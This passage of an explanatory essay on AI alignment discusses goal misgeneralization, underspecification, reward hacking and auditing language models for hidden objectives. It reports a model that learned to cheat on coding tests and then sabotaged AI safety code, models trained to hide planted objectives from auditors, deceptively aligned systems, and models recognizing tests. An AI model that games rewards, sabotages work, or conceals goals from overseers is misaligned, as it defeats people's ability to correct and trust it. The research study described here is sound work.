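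The end-seeking agent fits this argument because it earned every available point. Wentworth applied the same reasoning to an agent that behaves well only until its release, and to human evolution. Soares had used birth control to show that a complete criterion can still produce minds with other goals. Wentworth instead took it to show that having children in the ancestral environment was a poor stand-in for having children in the modern one. He reserved "inner alignment" for cases where a learned optimizer exploits weaknesses in an imperfect training process.

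The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on counting the training environment as part of the objective. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the training environment never exactly matches the one where the system is used, so in practice every problem would become an outer alignment problem. Wentworth answered that the two need not match if the system's architecture is robust to the changes people care about. That answer makes the architecture part of the specification too, so almost any design mistake would count as a specification mistake.

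Hubinger replied that his own definition of outer alignment covered only the objective function. Wentworth then updated his post, accepting that the others had divided the subject reasonably, although he thought their names for the parts were misleading. His restated claim was that a system will be aligned if it has a good objective, full optimization and no generalization error. Because this claim lists generalization error separately, it is compatible with the separate reading.

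### Fifty image classifiers

The inclusive reading has more support in mainstream machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently outside that distribution, which one the designer gets is more or less arbitrary.

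Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. Suppose it is 0.3 per day. Then $\beta$ could be 0.5 and $D$ 5 days, since $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, or $\beta$ could be 0.4 and $D$ 10 days, since $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. Both models fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%.

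D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two of these classifiers gave different answers about half the time, compared with 16% on the standard test.

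D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with the gender that dominates them in US employment statistics, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7. Doshi-Velez and Kim had counted a gender bias learned from text as a case of incompleteness. D'Amour and colleagues wrote that their models' reliance on such associations was "underspecified by the model architecture, learning algorithm, and training data," which is very close to the inclusive reading.

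"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from cases like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, where the training data support the bad pattern. A model that ignored asthma would have scored worse on that data. An underspecified pipeline could have produced a better model that did just as well on the test. In one of the paper's experiments, a model that predicts kidney injury did just as well on the standard test without the timestamps it might have relied on.

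The analysis applies to these models whether or not they have goals. Underspecification is therefore broader than wrongly acquired objectives, and most of the evidence for it is about learned rules.

### What the agents did when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they called the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

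The team then varied how many training levels had randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and higher percentages improved it further. Because an agent may run into the coin by accident, the team also estimated how often an agent that could not see it would collect it. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins did slightly better than that estimate.

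Later experiments confirmed the main result:

- Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs per condition. Agents trained with the coin fixed at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.
- *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a standard agent collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. Another agent continued to learn on levels with moved coins without receiving any reward information there, and it did go back for coins that the standard agent missed.

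Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, the agent earned points for opening chests with keys and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. In another game, an agent learned to go to a yellow line in a maze, but the reward did not specify whether color or shape mattered. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

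D'Amour and colleagues detected underspecification in the 50 image classifiers by changing the random seed and getting a different model, but Langosco and colleagues got the same wrong behavior across several seeds. The score left open the choice between the coin and the end of the level, but the rest of the training setup settled it fairly reliably. If the formalization includes the model and the training algorithm, as it does on the inclusive reading, then in CoinRun it looks more wrong than incomplete.

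The 2% result also fits badly with the original incompleteness argument. Kim and Doshi-Velez's slides said that more data or a cleverer algorithm would not help with incompleteness, but more data does help here if some of it has the coin in a different place. The agent that learned without further rewards suggests that a cleverer algorithm can help too. Kim and Doshi-Velez could reply that levels with moved coins are not just more data, because choosing them restates the problem, but that reply is fair only on the inclusive reading.

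### Correct rewards and underspecified feedback

Shah and colleagues called their paper *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, which seems to state the separate reading. But they attributed the failures to underspecified feedback, which was consistent with several goals. They used "specification" for the scoring function and "underspecified" for what the training data left open, so both readings appear in the paper.

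Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the system to have the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and kept losing points, even though it could observe this. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, and it was also the worse of the two, because an agent that did nothing would have lost no points.

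Another of their examples shows that the two objectives need not agree exactly in training. An agent earned points for apples, lost them when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Its training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since shields never earned points, but valuing them too highly had lost it few points. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

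*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this weakness of average scores by using regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. In the 100 levels with two moved coins, the end-seeker averages 9.8 out of 10, so training that only approximately maximizes the average score may produce it. But its regret on each of the two unusual levels is the full 10 points, so training that minimizes the largest expected regret would rule it out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes expected value, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret.

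This remedy keeps the reward for each level the same and changes only how training combines the rewards. A designer who accepts the separate reading could classify it as either a better objective or a better training method.

### When reward hacking spreads

A flawed reward and an unwanted generalization can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. Anthropic researchers described such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where they knew the cheats would work. One cheat was to make a program stop early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

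The model learned to cheat, which is ordinary reward hacking and reflects a specification gap. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways it had never been rewarded for. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but not in some tasks where it acted on its own.

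The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. It had learned something different from exploiting the same flawed tests, which a designer who considered only the reward could not have predicted. On the inclusive reading, the instructions are also part of the formalization, which now has to include how the model interprets its own behavior.

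The researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. It also does not show that the model had acquired an objective, because a general tendency to misbehave would produce much the same results.

### Whether the trained systems have objectives

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that any of the systems had an objective, because a goal can be attributed to any behaviour. As a commenter on Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) noted, every policy is optimal for some reward function, so even a robot that falls over can be described as perfectly pursuing the goal of falling over. Shah and colleagues did not require a system to represent its goal internally, and were willing to attribute the goal of detecting snow even to the husky classifier.

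The CoinRun agent looks even less like something with a goal when researchers examine its parts. It contains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest when the agent was next to the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the actor moved the agent straight through it all 114 times, away from where the critic's estimates were highest. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent may have learned only to move right and avoid obstacles.

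*Institutional AI* (2026) nevertheless cites these experiments as direct evidence of "spontaneous goal emergence." This phrase overstates what the experiments show if "goal" means something the agent represents and plans for. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

They did have a reply to the complaint that anyone can attribute a goal to anything. They compared two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One explanation treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other treats it as a device $d$ that follows fixed responses:

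$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability given to each reward or device before anyone sees the path. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. This rules out the goal of falling over, provided that $\eta$ is very small for such odd goals.

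They tried this in a small grid world where the only possible goals were to reach particular squares. A policy that reliably went to the square where the target used to be was millions of times more likely to be an agent than a device. A policy that got lost had about a 7% probability of being an agent. But the method depends on a sensible choice of $\eta$, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the environment grows.

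Some systems have objectives that anyone can read. Shah and colleagues described a simple program that learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. Alice dislikes all three, but the program happens to learn that she likes high prices and night flights. With costs in hundreds of dollars, her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, and the program's are 1, −5 and 2. The last two flights are invented:

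| Flight | Value to Alice | Value according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: \$700, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected: \$400, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected: \$800, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: \$300, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New: \$900, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights explain why Alice took the \$700 flight. They rank the new flights differently, and the program books the expensive night flight. It maximizes an explicit objective that is wrong, even though all the feedback it received was correct. The sceptic can still say that the designer built this program to have an objective, whereas nobody built one into the CoinRun agent.

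Ngo proposed looking for a neural network's goals inside the network. He defined a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that is strongly correlated with how the network values those outcomes. On this definition, a network that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. He mentioned an agent trained on Quake III in which researchers had found a neuron that responded when the opposing team took its flag. They did not know how that neuron influenced the agent's behavior, so it was only suggestive evidence of a goal.

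*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for keeping the distinction between goals and abilities. Improving a system's predictions helps if its values are right, but may make matters worse if they are wrong. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that goals and abilities can't always be fully separated, since an agent that proposes its own targets needs some ability to judge whether they are reachable.

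The sceptic is probably right about CoinRun if an objective has to be something the agent represents. "Move right" is still useful as a summary of behavior, since it correctly predicted that the agent would go through the wall. The view that a wrongly acquired objective is separate from incomplete formalization doesn't depend on settling this, because even if the agent has only a learned rule, a flawless reward still produced the wrong rule.

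### What the designer should repair

Researchers often disagree about which kind of failure they are seeing. In January 2023, Rohin Shah, the first author of the paper on correct specifications, published a post with two scenarios. In the first, people reward an AI for writing useful changes to software, and they always judge its work correctly. After its release, the AI forces people to approve useless changes all day. The second scenario describes the same case in more detail, adding that the AI knew it was in training and wrote useful changes to trick people. Of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, most called the first scenario a failure of outer alignment, and almost all called the second a failure of inner alignment.

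Shah traced part of the ambiguity to the objective. If the reward was "the change is useful," it was correct and the AI learned the wrong goal. If it was "a person approves the change," the reward was wrong. These two rewards never differed in training. CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is code that anyone can run on a level with a moved coin. Shah recommended using the distinction between a wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal to plan work on building a system, not to sort arbitrary failures.

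On the inclusive reading, completing the specification can require adding training situations rather than improving the reward function. A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that the reward for a situation that never occurs in training has no influence on the trained system. The robot's owner could refine her reward for such situations forever without changing the robot, unless she also included them in training.

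*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests that designers decide in advance what the reward function should cover and what they expect training to supply. People feel, for example, that a narrow AI should learn not to kidnap anyone even if its reward has no term for kidnapping. The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejected first capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting the system to care only about that loss. According to CHAI's summary, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argued that each step involves an unnecessary assumption or an unnecessary and serious difficulty.

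Both readings give designers a reason to widen the training data. This worked in CoinRun, where the researchers knew to move the coin, but designers generally have to guess which features of their training data have stayed the same by accident. Shah and colleagues imagined an assistant that scheduled a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learned to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever she preferred, and nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. Designers can also let the system ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and Nguyen found that this consistently improved the CoinRun agent's performance, but when the decision to ask relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after making mistakes.

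Inspection can help with the features that nobody thought to vary. A score depends only on what a system does, but interpretability tools might let the designer choose a system that does the right thing for the right reasons. If she also trains on the tools' output, she rewards the system's reasons as well as its behavior, and the two readings recommend the same procedure. Ngo thought that turning inner alignment failures into more visible outer ones in this way would be a useful step toward fixing them. Shah and colleagues warned that a deceptive system might then learn to deceive the tools as well.

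## Whether explanations can reveal an acquired objective

The owner of the delivery robot needs to discover its habit of going to lit porches, whatever she calls it, before the robot gives a customer's dinner to someone else. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanations could help people discover such habits. They called interpretability a "popular fallback" for criteria that nobody can fully quantify, because if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound.

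To reveal an acquired objective, an explanation would have to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the output depended on. Suppose a program that explains a delivery robot's actions reports that the robot went to number 12 because that was the address on the order. The house is right and the explanation is sensible, but the robot went there for another reason. Lipton had warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible and misleading, and Varshney and Alemzadeh had objected that such explanations are not the rule that makes the prediction.

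The person checking an explanation also has to know what to look for. The doctor choosing between two cholesterol drugs noticed that adherence was missing because she had seen patients stop taking their pills. The owner has only ever seen the light on at the right house, so if a faithful explanation included a clear path and a lit porch, the owner might think the light was a reasonable way to find the door.

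Finally, an explanation can reliably reveal a system's objective only if the objective does not shape the explanation. Unlike a drug recommender, a deceptively aligned system, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, would have a strong incentive to reassure people, because they would retrain it if they knew its goal.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models now explain their reasoning in the most literal way, by writing out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarized the evidence that these steps can differ from the computation behind the answer. Lanham and co-authors cut the written reasoning short or put errors into it, and the model often gave the same answer anyway. In experiments by Turpin and co-authors, a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer,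 but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

These results show that written reasoning is sometimes unfaithful, but it is still useful for catching a model that writes down a bad plan. However, Šekrst and Geld pointed out that this kind of training scores only the answer, so nothing in it keeps the reasoning faithful to how the model reached that answer.

People give unfaithful explanations too. Šekrst and Geld described an experiment by Johansson and co-authors, who asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the faces before asking for reasons. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The experimenters knew these explanations were wrong because they had a record of the original choice, but the robot's owner has no such record of the robot's goal.

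### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation for explanations, so that people would not take them on trust. To see what each would detect, suppose the robot has delivered every test meal correctly, always in the evening. The owner has a false explanation, that the robot goes to the address on the order, and a true one, that it goes to the lit porch.

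*Application-grounded* evaluation tests whether explanations help people do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Researchers measure whether people who see the explanations find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less, and ideally compare the results with those from human-written explanations. The robot made no errors in its test deliveries, so explanations of those deliveries can't help people find more errors. The researchers could count "it goes to the lit porch" as a new fact only if they already knew it was true.

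*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that need no experts. In one task, people choose the better of two explanations. Most would probably choose the false one, because it describes what a delivery robot ought to do. In another, called forward simulation, people read an explanation and predict the system's output. Over 100 ordinary evenings, readers of either explanation would predict every delivery correctly. If only the wrong porch were lit on five of the 100 evenings, readers of the true explanation would still predict all 100 deliveries correctly, while readers of the false one would predict 95.

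In a third task, counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change for the system to produce a different output. Readers of the false explanation would change the address to send the robot to number 14, while readers of the true one would change the lights. This task is the most promising for finding an acquired objective because it makes people think about situations outside the test set. Someone still has to change the lights and watch the robot to learn which readers are right.

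Saliency maps have done poorly in experiments of this kind. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* cites one study in which the maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures, and another in which they helped only a little with new images.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a stand-in for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives a general condition for relying on such stand-ins: success must rule out other internal explanations that would pass the same test and fail at the real objective. A test of brevity doesn't meet this condition for the robot, because the lit-porch explanation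 and its rival are both short rules.

One formal requirement for saliency methods could prevent them from revealing an acquired objective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* holds that a saliency method should give identical results for two networks that are functionally equivalent, meaning that their outputs are identical across a dataset. This is a sensible way to catch maps that reflect irrelevant details of a network. But in CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level could make identical moves on every training level, and a method that met the requirement on those levels could not tell them apart.

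### The cheese and the corner

Some researchers have looked inside a network that acquired a wrong goal without anyone planting it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

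Mini and colleagues first examined the agent's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, they could predict the agent's choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. They concluded that the agent has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

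They then looked inside the network for signs of the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, they could see high values at the location of the cheese.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the team replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese position they track.

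The team could also redirect the agent by setting a single number, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure their control, they took the probabilities of the moves $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ on a direct path to the target and computed the geometric mean:

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

In small mazes without cheese, the probability of each step leading toward the target averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. On a ten-step path, that increase would raise the chance of going straight to the target from about 1.3% to 2.6%. Moving actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

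This is good evidence that a trained network can represent something like a goal and that people can find the representation. It is weaker evidence that looking inside would have revealed the problem. The team chose this agent because its behavior had already shown that it misgeneralized, and they found the mechanism for seeking the cheese, which is the intended goal, rather than the corner. Someone who examined the network before anyone moved the cheese, and found 11 channels that tracked it and influenced the agent's moves, might have concluded that the training had worked. In CoinRun, where the agent seems not to represent the coin at all, the same search would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

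Researchers can test an explanation by changing a network's internal values and observing the result. This is stricter than the tests applied to most explanations, but more than one explanation may pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that there can be many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, even when each must be causally aligned with the network's internal states.

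### Auditing a language model with a hidden objective

Large language models are much harder to inspect, and nobody knows for certain what goals they have, if any. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors planted a hidden objective in a language model to test whether auditors could discover it. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers with long lists, for example, the language model would write long lists whether or not they were useful. The team also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model.

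*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed.

A developer has the training data for its own models, so a real audit could use it too. But data written to plant an objective can reveal that objective. The robot's owner could read all her training records and find only evenings when the right porch was lit. She might suspect that the robot had learned to follow the light, but she could not determine from the records whether it had.

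Four teams are too few for a comparison of auditing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat its investigations. They planted 14 behaviors in models, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. For each behavior, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave them 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

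| What the agent could use | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words another model chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus answers after changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools requires access to the model's internal activity, and it did worse than chat alone. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those false admissions. Other internal tools helped with some models. On models that learned a behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against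 confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. With it, the agent discovered that a model opposed AI regulation in 8 of the 16 investigations it ran, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But when a model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the tool only turned up features about the problems' input and output formats, and the agent still missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one.

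### A list of habits without the goal

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train models to report what they had learned. They planted known behaviors in several hundred copies of a language model and trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behavior. They then attached the adapter to models with behaviors that were not in its training.

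With the adapter, the auditing agent succeeded on the AuditBench models 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best internal tool. The lead over other methods may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for raw text continuations.

The adapter was less successful at finding an objective. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a public replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had 52 behaviors that served one hidden objective. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 with the adapter and only 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behavior nobody had trained directly. But no answer stated the objective itself, which was to get high scores from reward models.

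For the robot's owner, this would be like learning that it sometimes goes to number 14 and sometimes to number 9 without learning that it follows the lights. She could correct both habits and still be surprised when it went to number 20. But a list of behaviors can help someone guess the objective, especially if it includes one that never appeared in training.

### Translating a model's internal state into English

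The most striking audit result of 2026 comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method starts with an activation, a list of numbers that records a model's internal state at one point. One copy of the model turns the activation into a short English description, and a second copy tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate. Researchers measure the accuracy as

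$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the recovered one, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all activations. A perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld, the method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three of Anthropic's models.

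Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent use the tool to investigate the model from the 2025 game, which Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* identifies as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Šekrst and Geld report that the agent found the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders had not made possible. So at least one planted objective can be found from internal evidence and the model's behavior.

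Anthropic reported that the tool's descriptions often indicated that a model had recognized it was being tested, even when its output barely mentioned this. The descriptions indicated the same in fewer than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined. If a system can recognize a test, good behavior on the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Šekrst and Geld doubted that these descriptions explain anything. A description is rewarded for identifying the activation, which it can do without correctly stating what the activation does. Suppose the robot had such a tool, and the tool produced the description "a lit porch, which the robot is using to find the customer." The words "a lit porch" might be enough to recover the activation. If so, the tool would have scored as well with "a lit porch, which is where the robot wants to go." The owner needs to know which description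 is true, but the reward would not favor either.

Some evidence supports this worry. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions, true claims mattered more for the recovery than false ones, but false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated false ones. They did not test claims about the model's own reasoning this way. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every kind of audit they tried improved early in training, but long training could make some worse. They also found ways to reduce the number of false claims.

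Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions by experiment. In one case, they edited a description to say that a model would be penalized, rather than rewarded, for choosing even numbers. They converted the edited text back into an activation and used it to change the model's state, and the model's choices changed too. Šekrst and Geld accepted that the state influences the choice, but pointed out that the state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency to give certain answers.

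They argued that developers have no way to check descriptions of hidden objectives in real models, because nobody planted those objectives and so there is no known answer to compare the descriptions with. This is slightly overstated, because some descriptions can be tested directly. If the tool indicates that the robot is heading for lit porches, the owner can turn the porch lights on and off and watch where it goes. The test would settle this case even if she didn't know whether the tool was generally reliable. The argument is much stronger for a system that can tell when it is being tested, since it might behave the same way during the test whether or not the description was true.

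### What a planted objective can show

Planting an objective in a model lets researchers check auditors' findings against a known answer, just as Johansson could check people's explanations against a record of their original choice. The check can show that a tool misses something known to be there, or that it finds faults that aren't. But a planted objective is only loosely comparable to the robot's porch-light objective. Its designers deliberately trained the model to pursue it, rewarding behavior that fit, whereas the robot's owner never rewarded the robot for going to a lit porch instead of to the customer.

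Planted objectives also can't show how often training produces unwanted ones by accident. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) adds that audits of planted objectives tend to look for a single objective that someone already knows. A model trained on many tasks could have several objectives, or none that can be stated in a sentence. Most of the AuditBench behaviors, such as flattery, are closer to habits than to objectives.

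A planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warned that narrow additional training changes a small, readable part of a model, while behavior that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors from AuditBench. When they added a behavior after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behavior was already in the model from which they made all the training copies, the rate fell to 8% to 10%. An objective acquired during a model's original training would resemble the second case.

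An acquired objective may also be harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared models that showed the same planted behavior equally often but had learned it by different training methods. Training had damaged some of them, and one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. Across 19 models, a simple tool that translates internal activity into likely next words revealed the behavior better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The same tool could therefore work on an undamaged model but fail on a damaged one. Wang and colleagues recommended checking that a model with a planted behavior still resembles the original in other ways, but this check can't show whether the behavior itself resembles one that arose by accident.

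The maze agent avoids this difficulty because its preference for the corner arose by accident in training, but it is a small network in a simple game. Nobody has yet studied an accidentally learned objective at the scale of the language model audits in a case where the right answer was known beforehand.

### Whether other methods would do

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questioned whether people should want interpretability at all. According to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she argued that the concept is unclear and that people mostly value it as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. She concluded that they should focus on those goals and consider every way of reaching them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes her complaint that researchers were "characterizing one possible solution as the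 problem itself."

Specification gaps can often be addressed without explaining the model. A clinic could discover that a drug was a poor choice by following up everyone who was prescribed it, including those who stopped taking it. A lender can compare approval rates for different groups. An employer with two hiring models that make the same recommendations can change the applicants' neighborhoods, keep their work samples the same, and see which model's recommendations change. When a hospital has to weigh accuracy against privacy, someone has to decide how to balance them, even if the model has been explained.

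These methods, however, require someone to suspect the problem first. Clinicians who had never thought about adherence might not follow up the patients who stopped treatment, and an explanation could prompt them to do so. Krishnan's objection also fails when a scientist wants to understand something, because the explanation is then her goal.

Methods other than explanation do fairly well at exposing wrong rules learned from data. Testing on new web pages revealed that a program for recognizing posts about atheism had learned the wrong features, and testing on photographs of huskies in snow would have exposed the other classifier's reliance on snow. The asthma rule is a better case for interpretability, because more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it, while a doctor who read the rule could see the danger.

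So far the evidence partly supports Krishnan, even though acquired objectives might seem to be the strongest case for looking inside a model. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to reveal the problem and to fix most of it. In AuditBench, the best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) agrees that researchers should compare interpretability tools with such alternatives, and concedes that interpretability did not yet outperform them. It argues that the tools can still be useful in combination, and may improve most on problems that depend on understanding a model's internal workings.

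Finding an objective in a system that recognizes tests is probably one of those problems. Every behavioral method assumes that the system will eventually reveal its goal while someone is watching. If it never does, the evidence has to come from the system's internals or from knowledge of what its kind of training usually produces.

Even then, people may be able to prevent harm without knowing the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways to argue that a possibly misaligned system is safe, by showing either that it can't cause serious harm or that other safeguards would stop it. The robot's owner could fit its box with a lock that opens only when the customer enters a code. The robot would still take the dinner to the neighbors' steps, but they couldn't get it out of the box.
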